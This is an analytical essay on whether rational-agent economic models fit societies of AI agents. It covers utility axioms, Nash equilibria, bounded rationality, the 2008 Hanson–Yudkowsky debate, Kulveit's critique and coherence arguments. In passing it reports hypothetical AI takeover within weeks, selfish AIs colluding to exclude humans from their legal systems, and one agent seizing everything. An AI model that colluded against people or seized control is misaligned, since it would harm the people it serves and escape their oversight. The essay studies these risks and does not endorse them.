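# Can economics describe societies of superintelligent AIs? Rational-agent models and their critics

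## What is a rational agent in economics, and what makes one hyper-rational?

Economists predict how large numbers of parties will interact by assuming that each pursues its own goals rationally. They assume, for example, that buyers look for the best bargain and firms for the largest profit, and from these choices they work out prices, wages and who ends up with what. The method was developed for people and firms, but it could now also be applied to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most present AI agents run on a language model, a system trained on text to predict and produce language. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) repeats the example of an agent that is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an agent would have to buy, sell and make deals.

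A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. None exists as of October 2026, so economists' claims about a society of superintelligences rest on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Whether the theory applies to such a society depends a good deal on what "rational" means, and economists use the word in both a fairly modest sense and a very strong one.

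### Preferences and utility

An agent is rational in the modest sense if its preferences are coherent, which mainly means that they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, also likes A at least as well as C. An agent that meets both conditions can rank a list of options from worst to best. An economist can then describe that ranking with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to the options the agent prefers.

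Most real choices involve chance, and for these the ranking needs more structure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied it in 1944 with conditions on how an agent compares gambles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out. One is continuity: if the agent ranks P above Q and Q above R, some lottery between P and R is exactly as good to it as Q. The other is independence: if the agent prefers P to Q, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third option into both. An agent that meets all of these conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility:

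V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain €4 and a coin toss that loses €10 or wins €20. If the agent's utility equals money, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, so the agent prefers the toss. A more cautious agent might assign a utility of 0 to the loss, 0.6 to the certain €4 and 1 to the win. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5, so this agent takes the €4. Both agents are rational. The conditions for rationality don't specify what an agent should want, so someone who enjoys danger and picks the riskier road violates none of them. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utility either, because the utility function is an economist's summary of preferences the agent already has.

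When nobody supplies the probabilities, the agent uses its own beliefs, which can be wrong. A rational agent in this sense is a decision-maker whose choices are consistent enough to be described as maximising one utility function, given its beliefs. Even this modest definition has critics. The same encyclopedia entry treats completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of reason, and it seems odd to call a person irrational because they can't compare two careers.

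### Two kinds of equilibrium

To extend their models from single agents to an economy, economists look for an equilibrium, a state that nobody has a reason to disturb. They use the word for two different ideas.

Competitive equilibrium applies to markets with so many buyers and sellers that none of them can move the price, so each takes it as given. The market is in equilibrium when, at the going prices, people want to buy exactly as much as others want to sell. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave this model its modern form in the 1950s. Much of its appeal comes from two theorems, which Hadfield and Koh take as their benchmark. The first is that such an equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no change could make one participant better off without making another worse off. The second is that a society can reach any efficient outcome through the market if it first redistributes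 what people own. Both theorems need strong conditions, among them that no one's actions have side effects on bystanders.

Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, applies when each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20% risk from cobras. If nobody is chasing him, he should take the safe bridge. But suppose a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank and will shoot him if she waits at the bridge he chooses. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so he should risk the rocks, but she can work that out too, which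 gives him a reason to switch again, and so on.

No fixed choice is stable here, so in equilibrium both choose at random. If the pursuer wants the fugitive dead and doesn't care how, the fugitive should take the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, while the pursuer should wait at them about 40%, 34% and 26% of the time. The fugitive then survives about 60% of the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

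A game may also have several equilibria. If two spouses lose each other in a four-floor department store, there are at least four equilibria, one for each floor where they might both look, and they cannot determine which to pick by being rational alone.

### The stronger assumptions

Economic models usually assume more than consistent preferences. The economist Robin Hanson listed the usual assumptions in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008), part of a dispute with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether such models suit AIs. Hanson wrote that, unless they have reason to be more realistic, economists assume people know everything, make no mental mistakes and perfectly enforce every deal, much as physicists assume surfaces without friction. He also listed selfishness and immortality, but those concern what agents want and how long they live. A hyper-rational agent takes the assumptions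 about reasoning to the extreme. It makes no mistakes, computes without using time or resources, and expects others to do the same.

The assumption that computation costs nothing is the easiest of these to overlook. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in the 1960s that someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would, to comply fully with the theory, have to calculate that digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The standard theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so the agent can't be unsure about arithmetic.

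Perfect enforcement is a fact about an agent's surroundings, and it matters even when everyone reasons well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells the philosopher David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help with the harvest. The farmer with the later crop sees that her neighbour will have nothing more to gain from her once she has helped him. So she doesn't help him, he doesn't help her later, and corn rots in both fields. Both would do better under a contract that a court enforces, so an economist who assumes perfect enforcement rules this problem out from the start.

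The last assumption is common knowledge of rationality. Suppose every student in a class has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who has heard. Once one of them says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end, which makes it common knowledge. Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, and an article in *Scientific American* observes that they seldom state this assumption. Unlike the other strengths on the list, which an agent could have by itself, common knowledge depends on what other agents know.

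### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon thought that hardly anyone chooses this way. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he found no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity perform the calculations the classical model requires. He used chess as an example, estimating that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. When he looked only for clearly winning positions and the replies that might spoil them, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

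Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by information, time and computing power. Simon's main example was "satisficing", which means searching until you find something good enough. For example, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. He doesn't need to list every possible buyer or know the probabilities of what they might pay. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon added that the standard for what is good enough rises when good offers are plentiful and falls when they are scarce.

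Other economists treated this as a form of maximisation. In 1961 George Stigler counted search as another cost, so the buyer of a used car keeps looking until another look costs more than it is likely to save. On that view, a bounded agent still maximises, but under tighter constraints. Simon had shown the same equivalence in 1956, but he did not think it described anyone. To stop at the right moment, the buyer must estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that was already too complicated for him.

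Simon wrote of the limited computational powers "of men and computers", and a superintelligence would have limits too, though much wider ones. However fast it is, for any given bet on a digit of π, there is some digit that would take more computation to find than the bet is worth.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

The modest and strong senses of "rational" can differ widely, as a simple game shows. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins the prize.

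A player with no idea what the others will do might expect an average of 50 and so choose two thirds of that, about 33. A player who expects the others to reason that far chooses two thirds of 33, which is 22. The next two steps give about 15 and 10. After n steps the choice is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 1 at the tenth step and approaches 0.

Players can also reach 0 without starting from a guess of 50. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 67, and a rational player has no reason to choose anything higher. If all the players know this about each other, the target cannot exceed 44. If they all know that they know it, the target cannot exceed 30. Each further reduction requires one more layer of knowledge about the others' rationality, and with common knowledge of rationality only 0 remains. Everyone choosing 0 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. For example,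 if all the players in a group of 17 chose 30, any one of them could win the whole prize by switching to 20.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tested this version on 67 people in four sessions, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) for each round. In the first round nobody chose 0. The average was 36.73, so the best choice was about 25. Almost half the choices were near 33 or 22, the first and second steps, and no more than a tenth were at the third step or beyond. About one player in ten chose a number above 67, which no belief about the other players' choices could justify.

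A hyper-rational player in that room would have chosen 0, missed the target by more than 20 points in every session, and lost to anyone who picked a number between 1 and 40. Its logic is valid, but it starts from the false premise that everybody else reasons the same way. An agent that was rational only in the modest sense, but had a fair idea of how people play, would have chosen about 25.

Choices moved closer to the theory's prediction in later rounds. The same groups played four times, and Nagel wrote the results on the blackboard after each round. Across the four sessions, the median choice fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. The players did not seem to be reasoning more deeply, since the most common choice was still about two steps below the previous round's average. A cruder rule fits better, in which players who aimed too high relative to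 the last average aim lower next time, and those who aimed too low aim higher. Counting three further sessions with a target of half the average, about 73% of the changes by players who had not just won went in the direction this rule predicts. So a group can move towards an equilibrium that hardly any of its members could have derived. The experiment was small, with small prizes, and its subjects were people rather than AIs. Still, its results fit a doubt that game theorists themselves had by the late 1980s, when, according to *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps wrote an influential paper on how equilibrium might arise from boundedly rational learning.

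### Prediction and design

How much any of this matters depends on what the model is for. Economists often use the rational agent to make predictions. Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of this practice in 1953, arguing that a theory with unrealistic assumptions is good enough if its predictions are good enough for the purpose. Simon answered that researchers can also test a theory of choice directly, by watching people choose. Friedman had used the example of physicists ignoring air resistance when they calculate how a body falls, and Simon replied that they may do so only where air resistance is small. The guessing game partly supports both men, because 0 is a very poor forecast for the first round but fairly close for the fourth.

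The other use is to design rules. The economist asks which rules would lead rational participants to a good result, then tries to put them in place. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, suggest that this branch of economics may suit AIs better than it suits people, since AIs may come closer to the ideal of rationality.

A designer can also choose rules that require less of the participants. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the best plan is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. Bidding more only adds cases where you win and overpay, and bidding less only adds cases where you lose an item you could have bought at a profit. Bidders therefore don't need to consider how the others reason. If the winner pays its own bid instead, the best bid depends on what the rivals will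 offer, so each bidder has to guess how the others think.

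## Are economic models of AI societies too human or too rational?

Critics of the rational-agent model usually object that people don't reason that well. When economists use the model to describe AIs, they also hear the objection that the agent is still too much like a person. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in December 2008 on the blog they both wrote for. They were mainly debating whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world within weeks. Yudkowsky thought it could, Hanson doubted it, and by December each was trying to work out why the other still disagreed.

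### More minds, faster minds, better minds

On 8 December Yudkowsky wrote that what bothered him most about Hanson's analyses was that they contained "a lot of opaque agents running around". These agents behaved much like humans but were more numerous and cost less to build, teach and run. Hanson had developed this picture for ems, his word for software emulations of particular human brains, and Yudkowsky could see no difference between Hanson's ems and Hanson's AIs. The analyses described a world much like ours, except that labour kept getting cheaper, so the economy doubled every month instead of every sixteen years.

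Yudkowsky objected that such a model only adds minds, while AI could also produce minds that are faster, bigger or differently designed, and these changes have different effects. Ten thousand researchers can't do in one year the work a hundred do in a century, even though the total working years are the same, presumably because so much research has to wait for earlier results. A chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one person. He also thought it physically possible to run a brain a million times faster than a human one, which would let it do a year of thinking in about half a minute.

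Hanson answered in the comments that he had discussed communities of faster ems. He added that a company such as Intel already trades off how many hours its researchers work against their pay and experience, so a model in which only speed matters would miss a lot. He also preferred concepts that specialists had tested over decades of modelling economic growth. Yudkowsky replied that those specialists had only dealt with humans. That is a fair point, but nobody had tested Yudkowsky's alternative on an economy of AIs either.

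### Hanson's reply

Hanson gave his main answer the next day in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*. He found it odd to hear that economic models make agents too human, since economists usually hear the opposite. Their default agents are so simple that an economist usually can't tell whether the agents in a model are AIs or people. Since every model leaves out nearly everything, he thought the question was which false assumption would mislead most in a given case.

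Hanson then listed what a model of AIs should add. Like ems, AIs could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. Unlike ems, they might also buy and sell parts of minds, and they might let others inspect their minds to prove that they will keep a promise or that they believe what they say. But Hanson noted that an agent may have formed its honest beliefs through self-deception, so inspectors might also want a record of where the beliefs came from.

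In the comments, Yudkowsky conceded that AIs are "more like economic agents than humans are", apart from their ability to expand onto more hardware and redesign their own software. Hanson thought that the trade in mind parts already covered these exceptions, because economists assume that every product can be improved and have detailed models of how that happens. The two had all along been debating how easily the parts could be improved and how much a mind would gain from better parts.

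So the two men disagreed about what economic models should allow to change. Neither thought the agents in those models were too rational to stand for AIs. Suppose a model has one number for how much each improvement to a mind speeds up the next. If the number is low, progress is fairly steady and many sellers of mind parts can compete, as Hanson expected. If it is high, the first mind to pull ahead may leave the rest so far behind that a market of many similar traders never forms. An economist can model either case, which supports Hanson's claim that economics has room for self-improvement. But economic theory doesn't determine the number, and results that depend on many similar competitors may not hold if it is high.

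### Would selfish agents cooperate?

The two also disagreed about whether an economy of selfish creatures could work. Yudkowsky had written that if people were genuinely selfish, the economy would fall apart or at least need vastly more policing. He thought our evolved habits of working in groups hold it together. Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that selfish creatures might need somewhat more policing, but not vastly more, and that a global economy of such creatures "could survive just fine".

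Economists had already had this argument about people. On Econlib in April 2006, Bryan Caplan asked readers to imagine becoming totally selfish while everyone else stayed the same. They would still not steal, because they would risk years in jail for things they could buy with a little work. They would still mostly tell the truth and help their friends, so that others would believe and help them in turn. Caplan argued that if nobody would change much, selfish people could keep a society like ours going, though they would give less to charity and be ruder to strangers.

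Caplan's test resembles the one for a Nash equilibrium in that it checks only one person's change at a time. It assumes that the police and judges behind the threat of jail stay as honest as they are now, but in a wholly selfish society they might take bribes. Deirdre McCloskey, the economist whose lecture had prompted the post, raised a different objection in the comments, arguing that prudence can't explain why people have children and that business deals and hard work depend on something like love and faith. An economy of AIs could do without the wish for children, but its members would still need to keep their deals.

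Game theory can make the question more exact. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a selfish player cheats whatever it expects the other to do, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

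Now suppose they play round after round, and each cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats for ever. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. A δ of 0.9 can mean that the player is slightly impatient, or that there is a 10% chance after each round that the dealings end. Steady cooperation is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that, which is worth

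5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.5, both are worth 6. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14.

So two wholly selfish players can cooperate without police, which supports Hanson's side. Hume's two farmers, who let each other's corn rot, could also cooperate if they expected to be neighbours for many harvests. But the result depends on conditions that an economy won't always meet.

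For cooperation to last, the players must expect to deal with each other repeatedly, with no last round that both can foresee. If both know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in round 99, and if their rationality is common knowledge, the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Even without a foreseeable end, cooperation isn't guaranteed. Always cheating is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate.

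Cooperation also requires that victims notice cheating often enough. Suppose the victim notices each act of cheating only with probability q. Cheating still brings 2 extra now, but it loses the cheater 2 in every later round only if the victim notices. Cooperation then holds if q is at least (1 − δ)/δ. The victim must notice at least one cheat in nine when δ is 0.9, two in three when it is 0.6, and every one when it is 0.5. Whether a selfish economy needs somewhat more policing or vastly more therefore depends on how patient its members are and how easily they can hide cheating. Hanson and Yudkowsky give no figures for either.

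Finally, cooperation requires that no player be able to win outright, because a threat of retaliation works only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose one player could seize everything both produce, 6 per round, and keep it for good. That would be worth 6/(1 − δ), twice the value of cooperating, however patient the player is. Patience makes ordinary cheating less attractive, but not this kind of seizure, because a patient player also puts a higher value on what it could seize. Yudkowsky worried about such a world in *Singletons Rule OK* (30 November 2008), where he argued that one well-designed AI with no rivals might be better than many agents that could protect themselves only by constant defence and deterrence.

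Yudkowsky later explained that his remark about selfishness was about selfish beings with a human attention span, who can't keep an eye on everyone they depend on, and not about AIs. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code, so cheating would be much harder to hide. He was therefore more optimistic than Hanson about selfish AIs cooperating, but this frightened him because he expected them to easily agree among themselves to cut humans out of their legal systems. The repeated game can't rule this out, because it gives players a reason to cooperate only with those who can make them worse off by withdrawing cooperation.

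### Assumptions nobody writes down

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, made a more detailed version of the complaint that the models are too human. He argued that economists who model a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, usually change some of the numbers but keep the economy's structure the same. A model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thought the mathematics was usually right, and that the hard part was choosing what to keep. He worried most about assumptions so familiar that economists don't notice making them.

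Standard models assume that consumers are people. Firms pursue profit, but the profit goes to people, who spend it on things they want. If AIs came to own wealth and had goals of their own, their spending would probably count as consumption too. The economy could then grow without people getting more of anything.

Another assumption is that people's preferences are fairly stable and their own. Kulveit compared adults dealing with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old dealing with her parents, who can usually change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Such influence would be a problem for the theorem that competitive markets are efficient, because the theorem defines each participant's gains by that participant's own preferences. If a seller can change what a buyer wants, the buyer's agreement to a deal doesn't show that it was good for him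 by the standards he had before.

Models of competition also assume that an economist can count the competitors. If an AI's owner can copy it, split it or merge it with another, it isn't clear what counts as one agent. Kulveit similarly questioned the line between capital, which people own, and labour, which learns and makes decisions, since an AI could be both. He also noted that property rights depend on someone being able to enforce them.

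Some of this wasn't new, as Hanson had put copying on his list in 2008. Kulveit argued that most economists still leave such things out. He didn't survey the literature to show this, but two economists, who may not be typical, have said something similar about their own field. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. The other economist commented under Kulveit's post that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups, so a small change to an existing model is much easier to publish.

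### Ten assumptions at 60% each

Kulveit used a simple calculation to show how much unstated assumptions could matter. If an analysis relies on ten of them and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰).

He offered this as an illustration, and the figure depends heavily on treating the assumptions as independent, so that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. If the assumptions were either all true or all false, the chance that all ten held would be 60%. If they depended on three independent questions, it would be about 22%. The chance could also be lower than 0.6% if some of the assumptions conflict, which Kulveit thought happens in the worst cases.

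The calculation also treats an analysis as worthless if even one assumption fails. But Kulveit was talking about considerations that *can* reverse a result, and they need not always do so. If each failure had a one in four chance of overturning the conclusion, the chance that any given assumption fails and overturns it would be 10%, and the conclusion would survive all ten in about 35% of cases. That is still low, but it is nearly sixty times higher than 0.6%.

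Economists can also improve their odds of being right by reaching the same conclusion by separate routes. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2008 that he was less nervous about a prediction if several different arguments could each support it alone. If three independent models each had a 60% chance of being sound, and all three led to the same result, the chance that at least one was sound would be about 94%. In practice, economic models tend to share assumptions, so the true figure would be lower.

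A reader who sympathised with Kulveit's general claim asked for a published model whose conclusion no longer follows once AIs consume goods or influence what people want. He doubted that the models predicting explosive growth or a shrinking share of income for workers were examples. Restrepo (2025), for instance, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that labour's share of income falls towards zero. It is hard to see why this result would change if AIs rather than people spent the rest of the income.

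Kulveit replied that he hadn't wanted to make the discussion about individual papers, but he named two works he was criticising, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He put the odds of their central assumptions at about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, and referred the reader to analyses written by a language model for details. He named Anton Korinek as an economist who avoids these mistakes. Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* covers what economics predicts about such systems. But Kulveit didn't show that changing a hidden assumption in a growth model reverses its conclusion. Another reader thought he came close in his remarks on comparative advantage, the usual argument that people will always have some work worth doing. Even there, Kulveit accepts that the theorem stays true and disputes only how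 much it would help anyone earn a living.

Kulveit's critique is stronger against what people conclude from the models than against the models' own results. Restrepo's result that labour's share of income can fall to zero holds whether people own the computers and live off the proceeds, or AIs own them and people have nothing. Kulveit complained that summaries and social media posts about a model reach many more people than its assumptions do, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which of these worlds the economist had in mind.

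### The complaint from complexity economics

By contrast, Gregory Daneke, an emeritus professor at Arizona State University's business school, thinks the rational agent was already a bad description of people. In *Machina-economicus or homo-complexicus* (2020), he fears that AI will revive the idea, and he criticises Parkes and Wellman for describing AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic version of the perfectly rational agent. He argues that economists could replace people with simple machine models and then treat the results as support for a theory that had failed to describe people.

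Daneke prefers complexity economics, which studies the economy as a system of many different agents who keep adapting to one another. In this view, an economy is usually out of equilibrium, and bubbles and crashes may be more normal than stability. The agents have mixed motives, including altruism and a sense of fairness. They learn from one another and build institutions, which change how they behave. Researchers often study such economies with agent-based models, which simulate many agents following rules of behaviour to see what patterns appear. Daneke quotes the economist Axel Leijonhufvud, who said that standard theory puts very smart people in incredibly simple situations, while the real world puts very simple people in incredibly complex ones.

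Much of the paper is polemic, and Daneke doesn't test his approach against a standard model. He also wrote before today's AI agents existed. His evidence on motives is about people, so we can learn little from it about AIs, which might lack both our biases and our altruism.

The point about equilibrium applies better to AIs. The players in Nagel's guessing game moved towards the equilibrium over four rounds, but the game and the players stayed the same throughout. If AIs redesign themselves, or if their owners replace them every few months, each agent's rivals may change again before it has finished adapting to them. An economy of such agents may never reach equilibrium, even if every one of them is rational at each moment. Yudkowsky's complaint leads to much the same conclusion, although he thought that AIs would reason better than people.

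Agent-based models can represent such an economy, but researchers have to choose the rules the agents follow. They can check those rules against behavior when the agents represent people, but have nothing to check them against when the agents are superintelligent. Daneke himself concedes that complexity tools don't guarantee a coherent theory. The rational agent has an advantage here, because an economist can work out what it will do from its goals and beliefs, without knowing how it thinks.

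## Will highly capable AIs behave like rational agents?

That advantage only helps if AIs come close enough to the model for its predictions to hold, and Parkes and Wellman thought they might. They called the perfectly rational agent of economics *machina economicus* when applied to AI, and suggested that rational models could be useful for AIs even if researchers only came close to building one. This account of AI research fits how people build many AI systems, though Daneke disliked it. A developer chooses a measure of success (an economist would call it a utility function), such as the chance of winning a game of Go, and trains the system to take actions that raise it.

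Developers can fail to make an AI rational. A more ambitious argument is that this hardly matters, because a capable enough AI would correct its remaining irrationality itself.

### Self-improvement

Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of almost any design would come to act roughly like rational economic agents. An AI that can change its own software has a strong reason to do so, since a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. When it looks for things to improve, it will find that inconsistent preferences waste its resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person drives in circles without ending up better off by their own standards.

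Competition and evolution also push agents towards rationality, because rivals gain by exploiting an agent's mistakes. But this pressure only applies to mistakes that rivals have already found. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would look for all its weaknesses and remove them, as long as this didn't take too many resources. At the limit of this process, it would maximise expected utility.

He also noted that a system made of many parts can be irrational even when each part is rational. Suppose an AI has three parts that vote on what to do. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. By two votes to one, the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it goes in circles like the driver. It can fix this by dropping any one of the three preferences, but each fix leaves it with the ranking of one of its parts, so the parts will disagree about which to choose. Self-improvement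 might therefore make the AI's preferences consistent while leaving an economist unable to predict what they will be.

Omohundro had no self-improving AI to test this on. His case rests on the claim that inconsistent agents lose things they value. The standard argument for this claim is the money pump.

### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent with cyclical preferences would accept one by one, but that leaves it with what it started with and less money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay €1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and €1, then B for C and €1, then A for B and €1. The agent accepts all three offers. It holds A again but has lost €3, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

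An agent can also lose money by violating independence, the condition that mixing the same third option into two gambles shouldn't change which one it prefers. Suppose an agent prefers P to Q, but when a coin toss will give it R on tails, it would rather get Q than P on heads. It holds a ticket that pays P on heads and R on tails, and pays €1 to change the P to a Q. If the coin lands heads, it then pays another €1 to swap Q for P. It ends up with P and €2 less, or with R and €1 less. Either way, it would have done better to keep the original ticket.

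Simple pumps like these work only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. If the agent with cyclical preferences knows all three offers in advance, it can see that accepting B will lead it back to A. At the second offer, it is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A and €2 less, so it keeps C, having paid €1 for a swap it wanted. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that do look ahead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Johan Gustafsson with the most extensive set, in a 2022 book that uses such pumps to defend each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

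### What the theorem implies

An agent meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. We can therefore describe its preferences very briefly. With 100 possible outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs of outcomes and infinitely many gambles to compare, but 100 utilities are enough to predict every choice.

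The theorem doesn't involve money pumps, and it doesn't imply that an AI will meet the conditions, however capable it is. To conclude that a highly capable AI will meet them, people add two assumptions: that an agent which violates the conditions will lose something it cares about, and that a highly capable AI won't let this happen. Writers on AI safety have often called the combined argument a "coherence theorem", though nobody has proved the added assumptions.

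The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that even if an AI meets the conditions, this tells us nothing about how it will behave. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can describe it with a utility function that equals 1 if it does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. It then maximises utility perfectly, although nobody would say it was pursuing a goal.

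The same trick works for the victim of the money pump. If it likes histories in which it trades in circles, it has spent €3 on something it wanted. We can call the trades a mistake only if we assume the agent cares about what it ends up with. Economists usually make such an assumption without comment when they say consumers want goods and firms want profit, and most of their predictions depend on it. Anyone who makes such an assumption about an AI has to give a reason for it.

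*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, and considers what would happen if agents tended to become more coherent over time. It isn't clear that they would do so by themselves. The agent that lost €3 also made three swaps it regarded as improvements, so it has no obvious reason to count the loss and ignore the improvements.

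In 2026, defenders of coherence arguments pointed out that developers now train AIs by grading the results of long tasks. A system that goes in circles gets a lower grade than one that finishes, so training tends to remove that habit, along with any willingness to make circular trades. I find this a more convincing reason to expect rational behavior than the appeal to the theorem, but it is a prediction about how developers will train AIs and what the AIs will learn.

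It also leaves room for an AI that cares about how it gets results as well as the results themselves.

### Options an agent doesn't rank

Critics also question completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Defenders usually reply that people do choose in the end, but *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that Savage had already discussed how hard it is to tell whether someone is indifferent between two options or hasn't ranked them.

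A small bonus can help to distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. Suppose you can't choose between a job in a law firm and one in an orchestra. If you were indifferent, an extra €100 a year from the law firm would make you choose that job. If you still can't choose, you have a gap in your preferences.

Gaps seem to allow a different money pump. Call the law job A, the same job with €100 less pay A−, and the orchestra job B. You prefer A to A−, but you can't rank either against B. Suppose you start with A. Someone offers you B for it, and you have no objection. They then offer you A− for B, and again you have no objection. If you make both trades, you end up with A−, although you could have kept A.

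The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that a simple rule prevents this. The agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, for example, it may keep B but may not take A−.

The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its preferences are transitive where they exist and that it knows which offers are coming. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out Y when the agent prefers Y to Z. In that case, Y is worse than X and Z is worse than Y, so Z is also worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have seen this and kept X.

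*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that another philosopher, Petersen, turned this idea into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Adam Bales has also argued that an AI could avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. If they are right, the case for completeness is weakened, and so are Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions, which use completeness. Unlike Thornley, though, Gustafsson was asking what rationality requires rather than what advanced AIs will be like.

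An agent that follows the rule and gives up A for B commits itself to acting as if B were at least as good as A. Its later choices then fit an ordinary ranking, and an observer might never notice the gap in its preferences. The rule therefore limits economists only in that they can't predict, before the first choice, which ranking it will be.

Incomplete preferences have drawbacks for the agent too. Suppose an AI manages a forest for timber and wildlife and has no way of weighing one against the other. A coin toss will decide the effects of a new plan. On heads, timber gains 3 and wildlife loses 1. On tails, timber loses 1 and wildlife gains 3. The AI doesn't prefer either result to leaving the forest alone. But on average the plan gains 1 for timber and 1 for wildlife, so turning it down seems wasteful.

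*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that this kind of conflict is general. Negative Dominance is the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. This principle conflicts with independence if preferences have enough gaps, and the paper proposes giving up independence.

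The forest example also suggests why an AI might fill the gaps in its preferences even if nobody exploits them. If the AI expects many such choices, with the coin already tossed each time, it would gain nothing by refusing every plan, but accepting them all would increase both timber and wildlife on average. An AI that accepts them all acts as if it valued one unit of timber at somewhere between a third of a unit and three units of wildlife.

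Designers might prefer to keep the gaps in an AI's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI needs them, and that developers are wrong to collect data on human preferences by forcing people to choose between every pair of options. Forced choices can make a fully rational agent look boundedly rational. For example, someone with the two job offers might pick B over A one day and A− over B the next, and also say that A is better than A−. This looks exactly like a cycle, so consistency tests can misclassify a gap in an AI's preferences as an error.

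### The cost of thinking

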